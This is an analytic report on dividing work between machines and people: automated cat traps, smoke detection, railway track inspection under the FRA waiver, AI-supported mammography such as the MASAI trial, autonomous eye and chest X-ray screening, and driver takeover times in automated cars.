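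The newest model, with image recognition, fired at 44% of passing cats and at no non-targets in 601 trap nights (one trap night is one device in place for one night). This is weak evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than the older models. They made 11 errors in 4,723 trap nights, so at the same rate they would be expected to make 1.4 in 601. If errors occur at random, a model no better than the old ones would have about a one in four chance of making none. The result is also consistent with an error rate of one every 200 trap nights, about twice that of the older models. Faults put the new devices out of action for 102 of the 601 trap nights.

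All three Felixer models were out of action for about 15% to 18% of the time on average, and every device went back to the manufacturer at least once. Staff had to visit a remote site to find and fix faults. Of 24 cats known to have survived a firing in the main part of the trial, 18 survived because someone had not loaded enough cartridges. In two months of 2023, the Felixers cost 274 and 597 Australian dollars per cat fired at, compared with 299 and 571 dollars per cat removed by a professional shooter. The Felixer's cost per cat killed would be higher, since some of the cats it fired at survived, but it works every night and in all weather.

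Cameras recorded less than half as much cat activity in the area with Felixers as in a neighbouring area without cat control. But the study compared only one area of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the manufacturer, and one of them founded it. They helped design the study but did not collect or analyse the Felixer data.

### The skill needed to leave a machine alone

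In *The bush turkey among the cats*, the anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025) argues that practitioners do not experience the Felixer as a device they can "set and forget". She watched a ranger in a Queensland rainforest scrape the ground completely level with a shovel. He had also fitted a larger solar panel because little light came through the trees, built an aluminium stand for the muddy ground, and laid artificial grass to stop rain splashing dirt onto the sensors.

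Such preparation affects which animals get sprayed. The Felixer that fired at a bilby in Sturt National Park stood where staff had smoothed the track to look for paw prints, which changed the ground in front of its sensors. When people moved older models from the desert to other landscapes, the machines fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. Practitioners now generally run the newer models in photo-only mode for several months at a new site. One national parks employee complained to Reardon-Smith that everyone wants the output without having to train the algorithm.

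She also objects that people debate the ethics of facial recognition for humans but seldom ask what it means to use similar technology to kill animals. Her observations and interviews can't establish how often Felixers go wrong, but they show that skilled work on the device replaces some of the labour saved on hunting cats. A land manager who budgets for the lease but not for this work will probably get poor results.

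### Why people confirm smoke but not cats

A person confirms the smoke detector's alarms but not the Felixer's doses of poison, mainly because of time. A fire usually leaves a minute for someone to look at a picture, while a cat is in range only for a moment. If only reversibility mattered, the Felixer would need a person more than the smoke detector does, because a dispatcher can recall a fire engine but nobody can take back a dose of poison. Remoteness matters less than it might seem, since many fire cameras stand on isolated peaks and their pictures still reach a staffed room while the fire is small. Sending the Felixer's pictures to the same room would not help, because the cat would be gone before anyone answered.

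The machines also differ in their error rates, which can be tested harmlessly by running smoke-detection software on archived images and a Felixer without poison. If engines had automatically followed every alert from the 2019 prototype, 79% of the trips would have been for nothing, compared with 3.6% of Felixer firings aimed at the wrong thing. A smoke detector with a similarly low share of false alarms could reasonably send engines without human confirmation, at least to remote places where nobody is likely to report a fire. Govil and colleagues suggest combining cameras with satellites, since a cloud is much less likely to cause two independent detections at the same place.

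Letting a machine act alone is also easier to defend when the harm it can do is limited. Regulators normally allow only ten poison cartridges in a Felixer at a time, so even a faulty one could spray no more than ten animals before someone reloaded it. But a successful photo-only trial is evidence only about the software used in it. The manufacturer issued 11 upgrades during the 30 months in Sturt National Park, and any upgrade that changes how a Felixer identifies animals is a reason to take out the poison and test the machine again.

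## Dividing inspection between people and machines in maintenance

Railway track can fail in dozens of ways, and a machine that measures the distance between the rails every foot may still fail to record a missing spike. Railroads can therefore assign some types of fault to machines and others to people.

In the United States, the freight railroads and the track workers' union both accept dividing track inspection between people and machines, but they disagree about whether more machine inspection justifies less human inspection. Federal rules that date from 1971 require people to inspect busy main lines twice a week. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, allowed railroads to reduce this to once a week on lines that a machine also inspects.

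### What lasers measure and what inspectors see

Track geometry is the position of the two rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) lists the main parts of track geometry as gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), cross-level (the difference in their heights) and profile (how level each one is along its length).

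BNSF, one of the largest American freight railroads, measures track geometry with lasers mounted on locomotives. Jefferies (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that the system takes measurements every foot while the locomotive pulls freight, and sends them to BNSF for immediate analysis. Each stretch of track belongs to a class that sets its maximum speed, and faster classes have stricter geometry limits, so a dip that is acceptable on a slow line may be a defect on a fast one. Measuring from a locomotive also helps because a rail that looks level may sink under its weight.

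A human inspector walks the track or rides in a hi-rail truck, a road vehicle with extra wheels for running on rails, and gets out when something looks wrong. The inspector looks for rotten ties, missing spikes, blocked drains and washed-out ballast, the crushed stone that holds the track in place. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), twelve senators who opposed the railroads' request wrote that inspectors are trained to find 17 kinds of fault besides those in track geometry.

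The railroads don't claim lasers can find all of these. *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), from their trade group, the Association of American Railroads, concedes that people are best at inspecting vegetation, switches and frogs (the parts where one rail crosses another). BNSF also has a camera system that looks for broken rails and similar faults, and Jefferies says it found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) told Congress that no combination of existing machines could detect every defect covered by the safety rules.

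### Testing BNSF's comparison

For two years, BNSF tested automated inspection combined with fewer visual checks. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, this combination found 4.54 defects per 100 miles, while manual inspection found 0.01.

Other figures support the direction of this result. The FRA's own geometry cars found 8,452 geometry faults over 188,146 miles in the first eleven months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). People seem to find very few such faults by eye. *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (BMWED, 2026), from the track workers' union, reports that CSX inspectors found no geometry defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection in April 2026, while machines found 60 in 26,730 miles.

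The size of BNSF's gap is less reliable. If "per 100 miles" means miles inspected, inspecting more often lowers the rate. Suppose 100 miles of track develops four geometry defects a month. A machine that runs once and finds all four scores 4 per 100 miles. Inspectors who also find all four, but cover the track nine times, score 0.44. This could explain a ninefold difference, but not one of 454 to 1. In records BNSF filed before starting under the 2025 waiver, BMWED counts 719 defects found by machines and 156 geometry defects found by inspectors, a ratio of less than five to one.

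The comparison also omits the faults that the machines aren't built to find. CSX's inspectors found 252 defects that April, none of them the geometry defects that the machines detect. Someone who counted only ties and fastenings could wrongly conclude that the machines were useless.

A high count can also mean that the track is bad. The FRA later set a limit of 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles for railroads that want to reduce visual inspection, and a railroad at 4.54 would exceed it. The change in the defect rate once machines run regularly is more informative. Trains quotes the Association of American Railroads as saying that the defect ratio fell from 3.08 to 0.24 on track in the pilot programmes. That is good evidence that railroads repaired the defects the machines found, but it is not evidence about the condition of the ties.

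### A test with known faults

To compare detection rates fairly, researchers need to know which faults exist. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes field tests on two railroads, in Virginia and Texas. At each site, four federal inspectors rode over the track in a hi-rail truck and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A geometry system made four runs over the same track, and experts removed what they judged to be false alarms. An independent consultant then checked the track on the ground.

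Overall, the inspectors and the edited machine reports were equally good at telling faulty track from sound track. The inspectors did better on the broad category of faults that needed maintenance, while the machine did better on geometry faults serious enough to threaten safety. Both missed many faults because they tended to report that nothing was wrong.

The test was somewhat unfair to both sides. The researchers discouraged inspectors from leaving the truck to look more closely, as they normally would, and mounted the lasers on another hi-rail truck, which is much lighter than a railcar. The machines have also had nine years to improve since then. But the test is still a better guide to what inspectors and machines each contribute than either side's totals.

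### The unions' case and the railroads' reply

Unions support the machines but want them in addition to the existing visual checks. One union, BMWED, says machines can detect only 26% of track defects. Its president, Tony Cardwell, called the technology "a glorified tape measure". The union also argues that inspectors who see the same track twice a week notice small changes and can recognise combinations of minor faults that might derail a train.

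The railroads reply that track geometry reveals other faults indirectly. If ties rot or ballast shifts, the rails eventually move, and the lasers detect the movement. This argument is persuasive for gradual decay under a heavily used line, but geometry measurements don't reveal a fallen tree or a cracked rail that hasn't moved out of place.

Both sides can cite the September 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train near Joplin, Montana, which killed three passengers. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that worn rail, a sagging joint, unstable ground and misalignment together caused the derailment. It also found that an existing automated system, which monitors how a vehicle interacts with the track, could have identified the deterioration that day. Yet the senators' letter quotes a warning from the same investigation that automated inspection should not "supplant an inspector physically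 examining the track".

A simple calculation shows what the railroads' proposal trades away. If inspections are *T* days apart and each has a chance *p* of finding a particular fault, then on average

days until someone finds the fault = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Suppose an inspector has a 5% chance of noticing a slightly misaligned rail and a 60% chance of noticing a loose fastening, while a machine has a 95% chance of detecting the misaligned rail and no chance of detecting the loose fastening.

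| Schedule | Misaligned rail | Loose fastening |
|---|---|---|
| Visual check twice a week | 68 days | 4 days |
| Visual check once a week | 137 days | 8 days |
| Visual check twice a month | 293 days | 18 days |
| Machine once a month | 17 days | Never |

Replacing one of the two weekly visual checks with a monthly machine run would find the misaligned rail about 50 days sooner but the loose fastening 4 days later. The detection rates are invented, and the formula assumes that inspections are independent, whereas an inspector who misses a fault once will probably miss it again. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how dangerous each fault is before it is found.

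But the unions point out that all the large railroads already ran geometry machines voluntarily, and could run them monthly without giving up any visual checks. Jared Cassity of the SMART-TD union, quoted in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025), concluded that the railroads' real aim was to cut labour. Fewer visual checks do save labour, and they also reduce the time that inspection trucks block the line. The railroads argue that inspectors with fewer routine trips can spend longer on switches and other equipment that only people can inspect. Norfolk Southern said that this was why its 18-month trial had reduced the kinds of fault that machines can't find. If that result holds elsewhere, it would answer the unions' main objection, but so far it rests on the railroad's own account.

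### The waiver of December 2025

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had been testing partial automation since 2018. Six railroads ran trials, and an advisory group of railroads, unions and officials met 11 times without agreeing on what the results meant. For the next five years, the agency's waiver letter (FRA, 2025) gives the railroads part of what they had asked for.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
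|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine inspections | One a month | At least one a month |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

A geometry defect here is one that would force trains to slow to the speed of a lower track class. A severe, or "multiclass", defect would force a drop of two classes or more. To keep the waiver's benefits, a railroad must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, it must go back to twice-weekly visual inspection until it meets both again.

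A trained reviewer examines the machine's data, and each fault in it counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it an error, such as a false gauge reading at a frog. Someone must then measure every remaining defect on the ground. The deadlines in the table run from the reviewer's validation, not from the moment the train passes, and the FRA requires only that validation be prompt.

Field checks can introduce errors. At CSX, inspectors sent to verify defects that machines had reported could not locate 33% of them. Some were probably false alarms, but a rail that sinks only under a train may look sound to an inspector standing beside it. A railroad that dismissed every unconfirmed finding would therefore discard some of the machines' most useful ones.

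### Results from the first months

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines a week later. CSX planned to start on July 1. By then, according to BMWED, the waiver would cover nearly a third of the large railroads' track.

In their first month, BNSF's southern inspectors found 2,560 defects and its machines 157. At Union Pacific the figures were about 610 and 90. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) gives different combined totals, 3,573 and 454, and takes them as evidence against the waiver. This comparison is as lopsided as BNSF's, but in the opposite direction, because it counts every kind of defect while the machines check only for geometry defects. The union also reports that inspectors found defects on track the machines had recently covered. These show that a machine missed something only if they were geometry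 defects that already existed when it passed.

The union's complaint about coverage is stronger, because track that misses its monthly machine test and also loses a weekly visual check is inspected less. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles of track that its machines had not tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100.

Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026), published in September, reports that machines had found over 200 geometry defects on the waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspection alone. It also reports no derailments caused by track on those routes, where BMWED had counted three derailments in just over a month. Both can be true because BMWED's count may include derailments with other causes, such as a broken wheel or a crew's mistake. Five months without a track-caused derailment on about 2,200 miles of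 track is weak evidence because such accidents are rare.

These records are easy to misread, as derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) describes four derailments in one year just west of the city, two of them after the waiver took effect there on August 2. But Norfolk Southern said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so reduced inspections under the waiver can't explain the derailments, and a year with few derailments would not have shown that reducing inspections was safe. Union Pacific says it also still inspects more often than the waiver requires. The FRA warned in its letter that data from a railroad that keeps its old visual inspection schedule can't support a reduction.

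### Aircraft engine blades

The division is similar in aircraft inspection. In 2022, Jonas Aust and Dirk Pons of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand compared people with three technologies for finding damage on engine blades. People judged photographs on a screen better than both image-processing software and an AI program did. On the actual blades, a 3D scanner was more accurate than people but much slower. The scanner, like the track laser, compares a shape with the shape it should have. Judging whether a mark in a photograph is a crack or a smear of dirt was harder to automate. Image-recognition software has improved so much since 2022 that the result for photographs may no longer hold.

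Under American and European aviation rules, an authorised person or organisation must approve an aircraft's return to service after maintenance, whether an engineer or a camera inspected it. An airline can therefore use better detectors to automate the search for damage, but a person is still responsible for the decision to let the aircraft fly.

### Who decides on a repair

Predictive maintenance means repairing a part because data suggest it will fail soon, not because it has failed or reached a set age. Jefferies describes how Union Pacific does this for track. Trucks with cameras and lasers covered 644,000 miles in 2025, enough to inspect the whole network 20 times. Software looks for gradual changes and predicts, sometimes months ahead, which sections will need work. Track inspectors then use these locations to decide which repairs come first.

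A wrong prediction in this arrangement usually leads to a wasted visit or an early repair. Failures that the software did not predict are harder to notice, because inspectors who follow its list spend less time elsewhere. BMWED also disputes who sets the priorities. It says that engineers and managers reading computer reports decide which faults can wait, and that inspectors on the ground no longer make that judgement. A person makes the final decision in both accounts, but the two describe different degrees of human control.

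### Permission that ends when performance falls

A Felixer operator tests the machine before arming it, but under the track waiver testing is continuous, and a railroad keeps its permission only while its monthly figures stay within the limits. This is a sensible way to introduce automation whose long-term effects nobody yet knows, because human checks resume without new hearings if the figures worsen. Its value depends on what the limits measure, and the FRA's choice of measures has some weaknesses.

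Railroads choose how to group their lines when they calculate defect rates. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group, so a single monthly run could find 90 geometry defects, four of them severe, without exceeding either limit, even if most were on one neglected branch. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles into ten groups. A 220-mile group, tested once, exceeds the limit for severe defects if it has just one. BMWED calls it a warning sign that three Union Pacific routes exceeded this limit in the first month, but each may have had only one severe defect.

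The limits may also be too loose to give early warning. In April, before it reduced any inspections, CSX had 0.22 geometry defects per 100 miles. The rate could reach almost nine times that level before twice-weekly inspection resumed.

A railroad could also lower its defect rate without repairing anything by imposing a temporary speed limit just before the machine runs, since a dip in the track may be acceptable at a lower speed. The FRA expressly forbids this. A failing sensor would also lower the reported rate, without any dishonesty. If the machine began to miss half the defects, the reported rate would fall by half, and the railroad would find it easier to keep its waiver.

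Neither limit covers the faults that only people find, which are the ones more likely to be missed with fewer visual checks. If loose fastenings became more common, the geometry measurements might not change until the rails moved. A thorough walking inspection of randomly chosen stretches would show how many such faults the weekly checks were missing, and the FRA could set a limit on those too.

To check the machines, the FRA has kept the right to run its own geometry cars over waiver routes and compare the results. The FRA's cars recorded about 20 times as many faults per mile nationwide in 2024 as CSX's machines did in April 2026. The routes differ, and the counting methods may too, so this is not evidence that CSX's machines miss defects. Running a federal car over the same track in the same week would show whether they do.

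## Letting the machine settle the easy cases in medical screening

Medical screening programmes can divide work between software and doctors case by case, rather than by type of fault as railroads do. The software settles the scans that are easy for it and passes the rest to a doctor. Researchers call this kind of rule deferral. It appeals to breast screening programmes in particular because two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in Europe, although Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for this work, says about 97% are normal.

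### The deferral rule

The machine should keep a case if

expected cost of the machine's error < expected cost of the person's error + cost of the person's time

Suppose software gives each of 1,000 scans a probability *p* of disease and can report a scan as normal with nobody reading it. A missed case costs $10,000, a needless recall for more tests costs $200, and a reading costs $20. Radiologists miss 10% of diseased scans and recall 4% of healthy people. The machine should then keep a scan if

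10,000p < 1,000p + 8(1 − p) + 20

which holds when *p* is below about 0.3%. Say that ten of the 1,000 scans show disease, and that 600 scans fall below the threshold, one of them diseased.

| Per 1,000 scans | Radiologist reads all | Machine keeps 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 1,000 | 400 |
| Diseased scans missed | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Healthy people recalled | 40 | 16 |

Deferral adds nearly one missed case but removes 24 needless recalls and 600 readings, for a net saving of about $7,800. This result depends heavily on the cost assigned to a missed case. At $100,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.03%, and the machine would settle far fewer scans on its own.

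The rule compares the machine with the person, so a scan that is hard for the machine to classify is worth passing to a radiologist only if the radiologist would do better. *MAMMO* (2018), an early deferral system for mammograms, used two models for this reason. One predicted whether the patient had cancer, and the other predicted whether the first model's prediction could be trusted without a radiologist.

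Deferral also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. If scans scored at 0.2% actually show disease 1% of the time, the software may still rank most diseased scans near the top, but each scan it keeps at that score saves $28 and adds $90 in expected harm.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of deferral in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the scan to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Neither the woman nor the staff taking the images knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and rolled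 a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and after a first look at any mammogram scored 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined only whether a second did.

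*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, on cancers that appeared between screenings, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the counts.

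| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save nearly 970 hours of a radiologist's time. But nobody measured the reading time, and a radiologist may spend longer on a scan with a high score or one that no colleague will check.

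Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are the more important measure because they tend to be aggressive. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI narrowly met this safety target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

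The extra detection is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have surfaced later. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the rest did not include more of the lowest-grade kind. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question.

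MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from deferral, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, where most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced.

### Leaving the low scores unread

An analysis of the first 80,000 women shows what might happen if nobody read the low scores.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
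|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving exams with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of 244 cancers. A radiologist had to read for about 100 hours to find one cancer in that group. Six may be an underestimate, since the radiologists knew the scores were low and may have looked less carefully.

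Transpara's makers set its scores so that each would cover about a tenth of mammograms, not to give the probability of cancer. In Sweden, however, the top score covered only 7%. A screening programme must therefore use its own results to estimate how common cancer is at a given score.

Of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were made because the woman had told staff about a lump or another symptom. Software that analyses only the image can't take such reports into account, so a programme that leaves low-scoring images unread needs a separate route to a doctor for women with symptoms.

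Simulations on past scans give different estimates of how many cancers would be missed. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 Norwegian screenings. Leaving the lowest-scoring 55% of scans unread would have missed 2.2% of the cancers that radiologists had found, rising to 3.1% if the lowest 71% were left unread. In an older simulation described in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving 70% unread missed 0.3%. Differences in software, patients or sampling could explain the tenfold gap, and any of these would be a reason to test a threshold locally before using it.

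A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than MASAI by testing a strategy in which low-risk mammograms counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in March 2026. Compared with standard double reading, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Leaving scans unread can't raise detection, so the gain must have come from the AI support that radiologists had when reading the rest. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, the workload fell just as much as with ordinary mammograms, but detection did not change.

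In September 2026 Vara obtained the first European approval for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the approval covers only organised screening, not women who come to a doctor with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal. MedTech Dive notes that use will depend on each country's screening guidelines.

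Vara's best-known study, of more than 460,000 women, compared two radiologists with two radiologists supported by AI, so it did not test letting software settle the easy cases. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier study of nearly 1.2 million German mammograms that comes closer. In that study the software reported the likely normal cases, but only retrospectively, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

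### Eye screening without a clinician

Eye screening reached this stage much earlier, in 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a clinician interpreting the pictures.

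Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran the pivotal trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. They compared the software's results with a specialist centre's reading of more detailed images. The software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it. It could give a result for 96% of patients.

If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, software with these rates would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients, so nearly half of all referrals would be false alarms. An eye specialist examines everyone the software refers, which corrects the false alarms. Nobody checks the negative results, but those patients should return in 12 months, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a second screening to be useful.

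Staff retake unreadable photographs, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A patient who still has no result goes to a specialist. Unreadable images can therefore cancel much of the saving. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that when Google tried a similar system in Thai clinics, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because of poor lighting.

The strongest evidence from clinical use shows that AI screening can improve access. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had an examination within six months, compared with 22% in the second. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination, so even an imperfect machine could help them. In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists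 would otherwise read each woman's mammogram, so a machine has to meet a much higher standard.

### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which automatically reports normal chest X-rays. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software and estimated its pooled sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it flags, at 97.8%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice.

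Sensitivity alone doesn't show how safe the unread X-rays are. The case counts in the review allow a more useful calculation.

| Setting | Sensitivity | X-rays classed as normal | Abnormal X-rays among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 96.2% | 936,252 | 749 (0.08%) |
| General population, India | 66.7% | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (0.10%) |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 99.1% | 130 | 10 (7.7%) |

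The Danish software had the highest sensitivity, but it also had by far the highest error rate among the X-rays it would have handled alone, because most of the hospital patients had something wrong. The Indian software missed a third of abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of those it classed as normal were normal, because hardly anyone was ill. A buyer needs to know both the sensitivity and this error rate, along with how serious the missed findings were.

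Only two of the 11 studies followed new patients as they arrived, and the reviewers themselves carried out the larger one, which covered 575,549 X-rays in Moscow. It reports 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms. That would mean 45% of people having preventive X-rays had an abnormality, whereas the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The Moscow study probably counted false alarms differently from the others, so its near-perfect scores deserve little weight.

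### Errors that nobody sees

Deferral reduces radiologists' work and also changes it. In MASAI, one in 14 scans with the top score showed cancer, compared with about one in 160 in the whole AI group. Lång and colleagues expected readers to miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is common in a batch. But a day of difficult scans may be more tiring, and readers may give the score the wrong weight, as radiologists did with AI predictions for chest X-rays. They may also lose skill, a worry that studies of colonoscopy have raised.

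The software's confident errors are a more serious problem because no radiologist sees them. Retrospective studies of the version used in MASAI found that it gave its top score of 10 to 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists detected, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Some of the interval cancers that scored lower were not yet visible, but a programme that leaves low-scoring mammograms unread would find the visible ones only when a woman noticed a lump or came back for her next screening.

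A threshold can also stop working after a change in equipment, patients or software. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for managing radiology AI throughout its use, lists new scanners, new imaging protocols and changes in the disease itself as causes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Such an update may well be an improvement, but it changes what each score means, so the programme has to set its threshold again.

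*RAISE* recommends comparing the software's answers with clinicians' diagnoses over time. Scans that nobody reads have no such diagnoses unless the programme sends a random sample to radiologists. Radiologists in MASAI read all 30,464 low-scoring scans, and the results suggest that a random audit would expose a gross failure but measure a small one poorly. A random tenth would have included about 3,000 scans and, on average, 0.6 cancers. Finding none in 3,000 would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, which is five times the rate in MASAI. If the software had broken down and was sorting scans at random, the same audit would have included about 18 cancers.

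Larger audits use up more of the time that deferral was meant to save. To show a rate below one in 5,000, radiologists would have to read about 15,000 scans without finding a cancer, which would take 300 hours. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) makes the same objection to continuous checking by people. A quicker way to test software updates is to run them on archived scans whose outcomes are known, and Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms for this purpose. Archived scans can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, so a programme might return to full reading for a while after installing one.

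Vara's monitoring system tracks equipment changes, recall rates and cancer detection at each site, and returns a site to full reading by radiologists if the figures move outside set limits. But a fall in cancer detection can take a long time to notice. A site with 10,000 screenings a month might find 60 cancers, and that figure could easily vary between 45 and 75 by chance. If the software began to miss an extra 5% of cancers, the site would find three fewer a month, which would take more than two years to stand out. Across the 250,000 monthly screenings that run on Vara's software, the same loss would stand out in about a month, but only if it affected every site.

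Changes in the scores show up faster, because every scan has a score. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a group of hospitals whose software began to give different outputs. Monitoring each hospital separately detected the changes better than pooling all the outputs. The best method for hospitals without their own reference data scored 74% on a scale that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. The software predicted how tumours would respond to treatment, so the figure may not carry over to screening. A radiologist also has to read some of the scans to find out whether the scores changed because the software got worse or because the patients changed.

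## Taking over from a machine in cars and aircraft

A takeover is the moment when a person takes control of a running machine. A driver whose car is steering towards a stopped lorry has only a few seconds to act, whereas a radiologist who doubts a program's answer can look at the scan again.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts car automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as within one city, and needs no driver. Level 3 cars are very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Most of the evidence from real roads therefore concerns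 Levels 2 and 4.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it reaches roadworks that its software can't handle. The driver has to notice the problem, either from an alert or from the road itself. They then have to look at the road and work out where the lanes go, how fast the traffic ahead is moving and whether anyone is alongside. Only then can they sensibly decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act.

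If the driver takes *t* seconds to start braking from speed *v*, and the brakes slow the car at rate *a*, then

distance needed to stop = v·t + v²/(2a)

If a driver needs 3 seconds to take over at 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres before it begins to slow. Stopping then takes another 64 metres under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared.

| Time before braking | Distance to stop from 15 m/s | Distance to stop from 30 m/s |
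|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 94 m |
| 3 seconds | 61 m | 154 m |
| 10 seconds | 166 m | 364 m |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment. They took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert or no alert. Age had no consistent effect. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates alerts with takeover times about 65% shorter, and displays projected onto the windscreen with times about 15% shorter.

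Practice makes takeovers easier, which suggests that they are harder in ordinary driving than in experiments. A volunteer who has just done one takeover expects another, while a driver on a long commute may not have had to intervene for months.

Average takeover times also obscure the drivers who matter most, because individuals can take much longer than the mean and collisions come from the extremes (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). Suppose takeovers average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average needs 6 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 180 metres. The pooled experiments also show that the spread grows with the mean. If using a handheld phone doubled both, the same driver would need 12 seconds, and the car would travel 360 metres.

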